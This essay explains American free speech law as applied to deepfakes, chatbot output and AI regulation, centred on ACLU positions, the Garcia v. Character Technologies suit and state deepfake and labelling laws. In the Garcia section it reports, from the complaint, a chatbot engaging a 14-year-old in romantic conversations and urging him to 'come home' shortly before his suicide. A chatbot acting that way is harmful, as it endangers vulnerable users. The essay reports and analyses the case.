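# The ACLU on Deepfakes, AI-Generated Speech and the Regulation of AI

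## Who is speaking when AI produces the words

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a nonpartisan membership organisation that defends constitutional rights in the United States, mainly by suing governments and lobbying legislatures. Its national office deals with Congress, federal agencies and the Supreme Court. Its state affiliates lobby and sue in their own states and do not always speak for the national office. For over a century the ACLU has defended speech that most people dislike. In 1977 it went to court for neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. It also fights discrimination, now including algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system causes unequal treatment or results by race, sex, disability or another protected trait.

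Lawmakers worry about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video in which software makes a person appear to say or do things they never did. Some have proposed banning them, and others want to require labels. The ACLU opposes many of these laws because it argues that AI-generated speech (text, sound or images that come from an AI system and reach another person) has the same constitutional protection as any other speech. This argument is easy to follow when someone uses the software roughly as they would use a camera, but harder when the software composes sentences that nobody has read.

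### The tests for a law about speech

The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so a chatbot developer may censor its own product. It does apply to private lawsuits over speech. Since *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* in 1964, the Supreme Court has treated damages for speech as a government restriction because a court imposes them.

Much then depends on how a judge classifies the law. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, and it usually has to pass strict scrutiny. Most laws fail this test, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must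 not burden much more speech than that interest requires.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the law professor Cass Sunstein applies these distinctions to AI and separates out laws that favor one viewpoint over another. A ban on AI images that mock the governor would be viewpoint-based, the most suspect kind of restriction. A ban on AI images of any candidate would be content-based but viewpoint-neutral. A cap on the number of automated calls a machine may place per hour would be content-neutral.

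A law can also be struck down as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech the state may forbid. Courts let people challenge such a law even when the state could lawfully punish their own speech, since others may keep quiet rather than risk prosecution.

The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech. Fraud is a lie told to get another person to act on it to their detriment. Defamation is a false statement that damages a reputation, and a public official who sues over one must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A true threat puts its target in fear of violence. Incitement is speech that is intended to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Freedom Forum's *Are Deepfakes Protected by the First Amendment?* applies several of these exceptions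 to synthetic media. For example, a video of an invented attack, made with the explicit intent of getting a crowd to react violently, could count as incitement.

Nearly all of these exceptions depend on the speaker's state of mind, and none depends on the tool used. This makes them hard to apply if the speaker is an AI system, which may not have a mind.

### The ACLU's premises and two test cases

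The ACLU's national office explained its reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), a November letter to the Federal Election Commission that Brian Hauss, a senior staff attorney, signed with two colleagues. The letter is about deceptive campaign advertising, but its reasoning applies more generally. The ACLU assumes that the rights belong to the people who use AI. It treats the software as a campaign's tool and claims no rights for it. It also states outright that a new medium does not lower the protection, calling free speech "a right that applies no matter the technology used". For this it relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court extended full protection to video games. AI-generated campaign messages therefore get the usual protection unless they fit an exception such as libel or fraud.

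The remaining premise is that listeners have rights too, which lawyers call the right to listen or the right to receive information and ideas. The ACLU's letter only implies this right, by relying on *Sullivan* and its concern for open public debate, which matters to listeners as much as to speakers. The Supreme Court recognized the right more explicitly in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American addressee, so it did not need to decide what rights the foreign publisher had.

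A candidate for city council might ask a chatbot for a radio script attacking the incumbent's record on housing, change two lines, and pay a station to run it. The ACLU's reasoning easily covers this case. The candidate chose the subject, read the words and adopted them, much as politicians adopt a speechwriter's words. Banning the ad because software drafted it would burden a person's speech about an election. If the script contains a damaging claim that the candidate knows is false, the incumbent can sue, just as if the candidate had written the script alone.

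In July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review warned that if machine output is not speech, a column a journalist produces with AI may have weaker protection than one typed in a word processor, and that governments might subpoena unpublished text or prompts. The worry about weaker protection seems exaggerated if the journalist reads the column and publishes it as their own. The worry about subpoenas is harder to dismiss, because nobody has yet presented an unpublished draft as their own.

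When a student asks a chatbot whether a new rent law is a good idea, no human sees the answer before the student does. Only the question is the student's own speech. The software has no rights to assert. The developer chose the training data and wrote instructions about tone and forbidden topics, but it did not choose the words of this answer and could not have predicted them. That leaves the student's right to listen, which matters far more here than in the radio advertisement, where there was an obvious human speaker.

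It is unclear whether the right to receive information is enough on its own to protect AI output. *Lamont* helps, since it protected the recipient without relying on any right of the sender, but the magazine in that case had a human author. Both sides can also cite remarks from cases that did not involve AI. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a leading case on the right to receive information, the Court said that "freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker". Opponents of protection for chatbots can rely heavily on that remark. Supporters prefer Justice Antonin Scalia's observation, in a 2010 concurrence, that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

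### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first court to face the problem directly, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit over a child's death. The case concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk with chatbots that play fictional or famous people. The court ruled at a stage when the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the account that follows is the complaint's.

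Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he could not go a day without it. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team, and saw a therapist who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told the chatbot he was coming home to it, and the chatbot urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

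His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Some of her complaints were about what the characters had said. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages or provide a way to report problems, and the developers had programmed the characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering and a display that imitated typing.

The company asked the judge to dismiss the whole case on First Amendment grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sets out the company's two main arguments with some sympathy. The first was that courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product liability claims against makers of films, games and music, even where a minor had killed himself or somebody else. The second was the right to listen. The company invoked "the rights of listeners to receive speech regardless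 of its source", in a passage that the National Constitution Center quotes in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. This framing was shrewd, because if the rights belong to millions of human users, it does not matter that the chatbot has none.

In her May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway accepted more of this argument than many accounts suggest. Litigants usually can't assert other people's rights, but she allowed the company to assert those of its users. She compared it to a beer vendor the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. In a footnote, she added that a chatbot is not a "person" and is not protected by the Bill of Rights.

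That let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the output was speech. It had offered analogies with video game characters and with people on social media. Conway replied that resembling a protected medium is not enough, and that it matters how the two are alike. Video games won protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's part in the story. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of software behind a chatbot.

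Conway turned for guidance to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights still makes an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave the tool to work out what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

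With those last three words, Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected. She ruled that the company had not yet justified a dismissal, and she relied on one justice's hypothetical about deleting other people's posts, which is quite different from composing new sentences. Most of Garcia's claims went forward.

A defendant who loses such a motion in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once, as the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE wanted a higher court to consider the question early, and argued in its brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed another brief jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The parties had settled by March 2026, and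 no appeals court ruled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), the law professor Daniel Lyons wrote that the first court to face the question had "punted". Meanwhile, although no court had ordered it to, the company moved to end open-ended chat for users under 18 and to introduce age checks, as the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment* records.

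### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

People who want chatbot output protected make two kinds of argument, one about where the words come from and one about what governments would do without that protection.

On the first, EFF and CDT contend that a model's output can reflect the expressive choices of its developers and users, and that readers have a right to receive it whatever its origin. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a similar argument based on the right to receive information and on editorial control, the freedom a newspaper has to decide what it prints. Without playing down Setzer's death, the think tank argues that the Supreme Court has often had to protect speech in disturbing cases. Lyons goes further and argues that protection does not require a human speaker.

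The developer's choices seem to me<br>

the weaker ground for a single reply. A company that trains a model to be polite, or to decline certain subjects, has made choices about expression, and a law that dictated those choices would raise a First Amendment problem. It does not follow that the company is the speaker of every sentence the model produces. The right to receive is the stronger ground, because it does not need anyone at the company to have meant anything.

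EFF also argues from consequences, warning that if output had no protection, the government could potentially ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Becca Branum of CDT made a related complaint to Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that Conway's "punt" had avoided the consequences of leaving chatbot output without constitutional protection. The danger is real, though existing law offers more protection than EFF's example suggests. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even within unprotected categories of speech, a government may not choose what to punish by viewpoint. It may punish libel, for example, but not only the libel that criticises the government. A court could extend that rule to the ban EFF describes, but it is uncertain whether it would do so for output it had already declared not to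 be speech.

On the other side, Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intent to express something, and that a language model has none. Conway agreed with the company that the formal test for intent applies to cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but she said that speech must still be expressive. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's lawyers, called the ruling "thoughtful and nuanced" in a statement that the Center for Humane Technology published as *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

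Some legal scholars reach the same result for different reasons. The unsigned survey *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* describes Peter Salib's thesis that AI output is not protected speech. A related argument, called "speech certainty," is that a speaker has to know what they are saying when they say it, and a developer whose model composes a new reply to a stranger does not. This argument applies very well to the midnight question about rent law. It does not apply to the radio advertisement, because the candidate knew exactly what the script said. Its weakness is that listeners can learn from a text, or be moved by it, even if no one knew beforehand what it would say.

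The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik have warned that if AI output counts as speech, courts may be unable to treat AI as a product or impose liability for the harm it causes. Lyons's *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) answers that a law may still punish output that falls into an unprotected category. That is right but incomplete, because most of those categories require a particular state of mind. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a senator, it is unclear who knew that the statement was false. Lawyers can examine what the developer knew about how its model tends to behave, but that is a different inquiry from asking what a newspaper editor knew about one story.

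Claims about design can avoid some of this problem. Conway noted that courts distinguish the ideas in a medium from the thing that delivers them, and that a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for a crash. A missing age check is not an idea, but the stuttering and imitation typing are harder to classify because they are part of how a character talks.

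### What the ACLU has said about chatbots

The ACLU's national office does not appear to have taken a public position on whether a chatbot reply that no human has reviewed is protected speech, though an affiliate may have. The briefs in *Garcia* come from other groups, which are frequent allies of the ACLU but do not speak for it. ACLU and CDT's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed in March 2026, defends an AI company's public advocacy about surveillance, which is ordinary speech by people. A different coalition, including FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute, argued in the same dispute that the company's chatbot, Claude, is itself "fundamentally expressive", as Cato puts it in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

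The same silence surrounds the GUARD Act, the most prominent federal bill on chatbots and children. Its lead sponsor is Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, the bill would bar companies from letting minors use AI companions, require chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and make users of all ages prove their age with something like an identity document, a face scan or financial data. It defines a chatbot as a system whose answers are not "fully predetermined" by its developers, which covers a lot of ordinary software. The Record reported fines of up to $100,000 per violation, while IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* put the figure at $250,000. According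 to the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), the committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11 with a replacement text, so some criticism of the original wording may no longer apply.

EFF called the original GUARD Act an age-gating mandate that could reach nearly every public chatbot. The R Street Institute, in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, considers it unconstitutional. By contrast, Joel Thayer argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that chatbots get weaker protection because they answer one user at a time and are not public squares, and that legislatures may require accounts and age checks. He relies partly on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual material.

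The ACLU represented the losing challengers in *Paxton*, so its general suspicion of online age checks is well known. Its stated premises would also let it raise concerns about the GUARD Act without settling whether a chatbot speaks. Requiring adults to show an identity document before typing a question burdens their own speech, and perhaps their anonymity. A teenager who wants help with an essay has a claim to receive information. *Paxton* concerned material that states may lawfully keep from minors, which does not include homework answers.

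The premises are much less helpful in a suit like Garcia's. The principle that new technology does not lower the protection for speech doesn't help decide whether something is speech, and the rights of people who use AI as a tool do not obviously cover words that no person chose. Only the right to listen covers such words, and it is the one premise that the ACLU's 2023 letter does not develop.

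## When a deepfake may be banned

Most deepfakes have an obvious human speaker, because somebody chose the victim, invented the scene and posted the result. Lawmakers want to ban deepfakes because they deceive people. Under American law, though, a statement about politics does not lose its protection just because it is false.

### Why the law protects some lies

In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that got several facts wrong, including how often the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested him. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The justices reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will make mistakes, and that if any mistake can ruin them, they will also keep quiet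 about things that are true. The actual malice rule comes from this case. Despite its name, the rule concerns what the speaker knew, not spite.

*Sullivan* offers little protection to someone who forges a video, because forgers know the video is false. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is more relevant. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, a lie that federal law made a crime. Six justices voted to strike the law down, but for different reasons. Four refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for false statements. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that political lies are more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is also more dangerous because a prosecution could itself swing an election.

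The split leaves some room for deepfake laws. Anyone could check Alvarez's boast against a list of medal winners, whereas a forged recording looks like evidence. Still, six justices wanted more than falsity, and the laws against lying that they approved of usually involve a specific harm, such as losing money to a fraud.

### The ACLU's letter to the election regulator

In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to declare that deliberately deceptive AI advertisements violate an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation". The ban forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to act for a rival candidate or party in a way that damages the rival.

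In its November 2023 letter, the ACLU argued that this ban covers lies about the source of an advertisement but not lies about its content. On this reading, a campaign would violate the ban by mailing out a leaflet under its opponent's name, but not by running an ad under its own name with a fabricated video of the opponent condoning police brutality. Voters know who paid for the video ad and can be suspicious of it. The ACLU concluded that most AI-generated ads fall outside the ban, and that the FEC could not extend it without Congress.

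Public Citizen argues that a deepfake attributes words to the opponent that they never said, so the campaign behind it is in effect speaking as the opponent. The argument has some merit, because viewers fooled by the video think they are hearing the opponent's own words. But it stretches a statute about posing as a rival's representative, especially when the ad names the campaign that paid for it.

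Where the ban applies, the ACLU asked the FEC to punish a speaker only after finding that the speaker intended to deceive and that the ad was reasonably likely to deceive "persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension". The ACLU read Public Citizen's petition as asking the FEC to presume intent whenever a campaign used a deepfake. It objected that *Sullivan* rules out presuming actual malice in cases about public figures, so the FEC would have to look at what each speaker actually intended.

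These requirements matter most for parody, which often works by fooling people for a moment. The ACLU wanted parody exempt from both the ban and any duty to carry a disclaimer. It added that a missing disclaimer should not count as proof of deceit.

In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new regulation and instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ACLU had similarly asked the FEC to treat AI ads like other ads. The rule did not settle the argument about source and content, or extend the ban to people with no connection to a campaign, except those who pose as a candidate to raise money.

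### A fake confession and a fake voting date

Suppose that a week before an election, an anonymous account posts a realistic fake video of a candidate for sheriff admitting to taking bribes. The federal ban doesn't cover it, but a state could write the ACLU's two requirements into its own law, and the forger would probably meet both. The candidate could also sue for defamation and should be able to show actual malice, but a verdict two years later wouldn't change the election result.

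The ACLU's test is harder to apply to people who share the video. A voter who believes the confession and passes it on has no intent to deceive. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed against a California deepfake law, gives the example of Eliot Higgins, an investigative journalist who used AI in March 2023 to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. Higgins told his followers that he had made the pictures, but other people spread them without saying so. Under the ACLU's test, the same picture could be lawful when one account posts it and unlawful when another does.

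Suppose a phone call in the governor's cloned voice tells people to vote on Wednesday, although the polls close on Tuesday. The caller lies about who is speaking and about a fact nobody seriously disputes, and anyone who believes the call misses the chance to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

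In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. Soon afterward, the ACLU of Georgia, a state affiliate, responded to a bill in Georgia's senate that would have made deceptive election deepfakes a crime. *The ACLU Fights for Your Constitutional Right to Make Deepfakes* (WIRED, 2024) reports that the affiliate's Sarah Hunt-Blackwell asked senators to remove the criminal penalties and to exempt news organizations that republish deepfakes in their reporting. The affiliate accepts a narrow rule against lies about when and where to vote. The session ended before the bill could pass.

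That narrow rule might not have covered the New Hampshire calls. The fake Biden told Democrats that their votes would make a difference in November, "not this Tuesday", but he didn't give a wrong date or place for voting. A law that covered the calls would also have to cover lies about the consequences of voting, which are closer to ordinary political argument. Under existing law, federal regulators fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

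Courts may also limit laws against voting lies when those laws cover more than the dates and places of voting. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, exempted the conservative Minnesota Voters Alliance from the state's election misinformation law, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). That law also covers false claims about who is eligible to vote, which is sometimes the subject of real legal disputes.

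### The California and Minnesota cases

California's laws were much broader. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later, by their own account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024, since updated).

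The first law, AB 2839, banned realistic fake media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment if it was likely to do certain kinds of harm. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content, which triggered strict scrutiny, because it punished deepfakes that could hurt a candidate's chances but not those that could help.

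California argued that AB 2839 was about defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed because the law covered harm to "electoral prospects" as well as to reputations, and required only that harm be reasonably likely. Unlike a fraud law, it did not require that anyone had relied on the lie and suffered for it. He was most troubled that anyone who received the material could sue, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

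Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the Biden calls and research showing that deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they vote. But he thought California could have chosen narrower means. It could have punished only lies that actually interfere with voting, punished only false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or let only harmed candidates sue. The second option is close to what the ACLU of Georgia accepts.

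The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) defended the law in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). According to Mendez, EPIC compared AB 2839 with long-standing laws against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly". Public Citizen and the Campaign Legal Center, an election-law group that also supported the FEC petition, argue that voters cannot choose well if they can't tell what a candidate really said, and that a correction often comes too late. California's expert similarly told the court that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread faster than a government can respond.

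The plaintiffs' expert replied that tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, already work at scale. Mendez found that California had not shown otherwise. This is the least convincing part of his ruling, since a note on X doesn't help someone who hears the fake in a phone call or a private group chat. But his other objections don't depend on it. A law that lets any recipient sue a person for reposting a joke is too broad even if corrections rarely work. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana used similar reasoning to block the state from using its deepfake law against one political committee, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records.

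California's second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to respond within 36 hours when users reported an election deepfake, and to remove some deepfakes within 72 hours. Mendez blocked it on a different ground, Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops people from suing platforms over what users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. In its brief, X Corp. notes that the law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections alone, and argues that no platform can know everything each of them has or hasn't said.

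Minnesota makes some election deepfakes a crime. The speaker must know that the item is a deepfake, or recklessly disregard whether it is, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. This comes closer to the ACLU's test than California's law did, but it doesn't require an intent to deceive, and everyone who makes a campaign ad intends to influence an election. Kohls and a state legislator brought the first challenge to the law. In January 2025 a judge refused to block it, partly because Kohls's labeled parodies didn't meet the law's definition of a deepfake.

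X Corp. filed its own challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025. The case has stalled over whether the company may sue. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the judge to dismiss an amended complaint, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The ACLU seems to have stayed out of these cases. Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 lists only two outside groups, EPIC and the trade association NetChoice. In the AB 2655 appeal, two free speech groups supported the challengers in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). WIRED reported in July 2024 that the ACLU had not yet sued any government over a law on generative AI. There is no sign that it has sued over a deepfake law since, though a filing by a state affiliate would be easy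 to miss.

### Sexual deepfakes

A fake sexual image of a private person harms that person and usually adds nothing to public debate. ACLU staff told WIRED that they do not oppose narrow laws against such images. But Jenna Leventoff, a senior policy counsel, said that existing laws, such as those against harassment, can generally deal with many of the problems.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University who has campaigned for years against this kind of abuse, disagreed. She told WIRED that if existing laws worked, prosecutions would have risen along with the abuse, but they had not. Harassment laws generally require proof that the offender meant to harm a particular victim, but many people who make these images have never met the person in them. Franks's argument is stronger, because the woman depicted suffers even if the man who made the images only wanted to amuse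 strangers and had no wish to distress her.

The ACLU dealt with the question of intent in 2014, when it sued on behalf of booksellers and publishers over an Arizona law against sharing nude pictures without consent. The law did not require intent to harm, and the ACLU argued that it could make criminals of people who sold art books or published newsworthy photographs. Arizona agreed not to enforce it and later passed a version that requires intent to harm.

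Courts have since been fairly receptive to narrow laws. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on sharing real sexual images without consent and upheld it. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a girl's face onto a sexual image of an adult and sent it to her. So a state can sometimes punish a sexual deepfake even if it counts as protected speech.

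Congress answered much of Franks's complaint with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher either intended harm or caused it. A prosecutor can therefore prove that the victim suffered distress instead of proving that the publisher intended it.

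The act also requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, and this part has drawn more criticism. Platforms have a reason to remove too much, since they risk very little by doing so but face federal regulators if they remove too little. EFF warned that people would use false reports to take down lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which Franks leads, welcomed the new crime but also thought the removal system was open to misuse. It is not clear whether the ACLU's national office took a position on the act.

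### Likeness rights and platforms

Another approach is to give everyone a property right in their likeness and voice. The No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill from January 2024, would have created such a right and let heirs inherit it. People depicted without permission could have sued those who made or spread the fake. The ACLU, EFF and other groups opposed the bill, arguing that the threat of lawsuits would scare people away from satire, parody and opinion. Its sponsor, Representative María Elvira Salazar, replied that the bill expressly recognized First Amendment protections.

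That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a defense helps only after somebody has sued, and a comedian who expects to win may still be unable to pay for the case. The NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, is more carefully drafted, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. But the right it would create could last up to 70 years after a person's death, and platforms would again have to remove material when notified. The harm is also less clear than with sexual images. A singer whose cloned voice sells records has lost income, but a politician whose cloned voice appears in a sketch may have lost only some dignity.

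Removal duties like these fall on platforms, whose protection under Section 230 the ACLU has long defended. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it urged the Supreme Court to keep protecting platforms when their algorithms recommend users' posts. The same reasoning easily covers a deepfake that a user makes elsewhere and uploads, since a platform liable for every upload would delete a lot of lawful speech. It is harder to apply to an image made by the platform's own AI, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, and a company whose software generates the image has arguably helped to create it.

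### Minnesota's nudification law

A Minnesota law in force since August 1, 2026 prohibits website operators, developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued a few days before the law took effect.

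The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), describes Minnesota's law as a strict-liability law, meaning the state does not have to prove that the company knew about the image or was careless. The law applies both to firms that advertise undressing apps and to firms that try hard to block such images but miss one. xAI puts itself in the second group. It says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, and it has sued users who it says got around them, MPR News reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota says it acted because of a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine.

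In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices did not think obscenity deserved protection, but they worried that a bookseller who faced jail for an unread book would sell only the few he had time to inspect, and customers would lose access to the rest, including lawful ones. A developer facing $500,000 per image might likewise block any picture of a person in a swimsuit, or stop editing photos of people.

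The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller can read a book before selling it, while no employee looks at an image before the software delivers it. If liability required knowledge of each image, no developer would be liable. A better rule might hold a company liable if it knew that its product readily makes such images, or recklessly ignored the signs. That would apply the idea behind actual malice to the product's general behavior. It would cover the undressing app and, depending on the evidence, might cover Grok Imagine.

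The courts have not ruled on that question. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360 reports in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues. The U.S. Justice Department had already taken xAI's side, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The technology blog Techdirt, a less likely ally, had also sided with xAI, calling the law very badly drafted in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). Kosseff thinks the Eighth Circuit may now decide what an AI company has to know before a state can hold it liable.

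## Compulsory labels on AI content

A legislature that doubts it can ban election deepfakes may require labels instead. Thirty-one states have passed laws on AI in political media (Flavin, 2026, *Vermont’s ‘slopaganda’ problem*), and many of them allow a deepfake if a notice identifies it as one. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored Montana's law, defends it on this ground in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure."

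### Why a label can violate the First Amendment

A law compels speech when it requires people to say something they otherwise wouldn't. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that public schools could not make children salute the flag. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. An editor who had to give up space after every criticism might print less of it, even though the law didn't ban publishing anything.

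A law that requires people to state accurate facts can still violate the First Amendment. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. The Court reasoned that making people say something they would not otherwise say changes the content of their speech.

Many label laws are also bans on deepfakes, with an exception for those that carry a notice. Anyone who posts a deepfake without the notice faces a penalty, so the law is effectively a ban for a satirist who refuses to add one.

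### The ACLU of Vermont's testimony

Vermont's S.23 was a bill of this kind. Its critics included the ACLU of Vermont, whose advocacy director, Falko Schilling, testified to a House committee in April 2025. In *On S.23, Use of Synthetic Media in Elections*, Schilling first objects that the bill singled out speech about candidates, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. He cited a 2023 appeals court decision against a North Carolina law on false, derogatory statements about candidates. The judges observed that the law still let people lie as much as they liked about celebrities or business owners.

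This argument can't be enough by itself, because laws that make campaigns put their names on advertisements also single out election speech, and courts uphold them. Schilling answered that courts have upheld election disclosures only for paid advertising in mass media, and only when the disclosure identifies who is behind the ad. S.23 met neither condition, because it would have covered a private citizen's YouTube post or a video shown only to friends, and its notice was about the content rather than who was behind it.

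The distinction between source and content is sound, but it depends on the label's wording. A sponsor's name doesn't comment on the message, whereas Vermont's notice does by stating that the item "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" (reproduced in the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *What You Need to Know About Use of Deceptive & Fraudulent Synthetic Media*, 2026). A notice reading "AI-generated voice" would be closer to a disclosure of source, because it would tell listeners only that the candidate isn't speaking.

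One of Schilling's examples was an AI-generated video of Donald Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, with the caption "Long Live the Real King." Kissing feet is an ancient sign of submission, so without a label, viewers would understand within seconds that the joke is that Musk holds the power. With Vermont's notice, they would also read that the conduct did not occur, though hardly anyone would have thought it did. The notice would compete with the caption for attention and attach an official-sounding denial to a joke about who really runs the government.

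Schilling quoted a court in a case about a fake police department Facebook page: "A parody need not spoil its own punchline by declaring itself a parody." The national ACLU had made the same objection to parody disclaimers in its 2023 letter. Judge Mendez accepted a version of it when he struck down California's law, which let satirists post deepfakes only if they labeled them.

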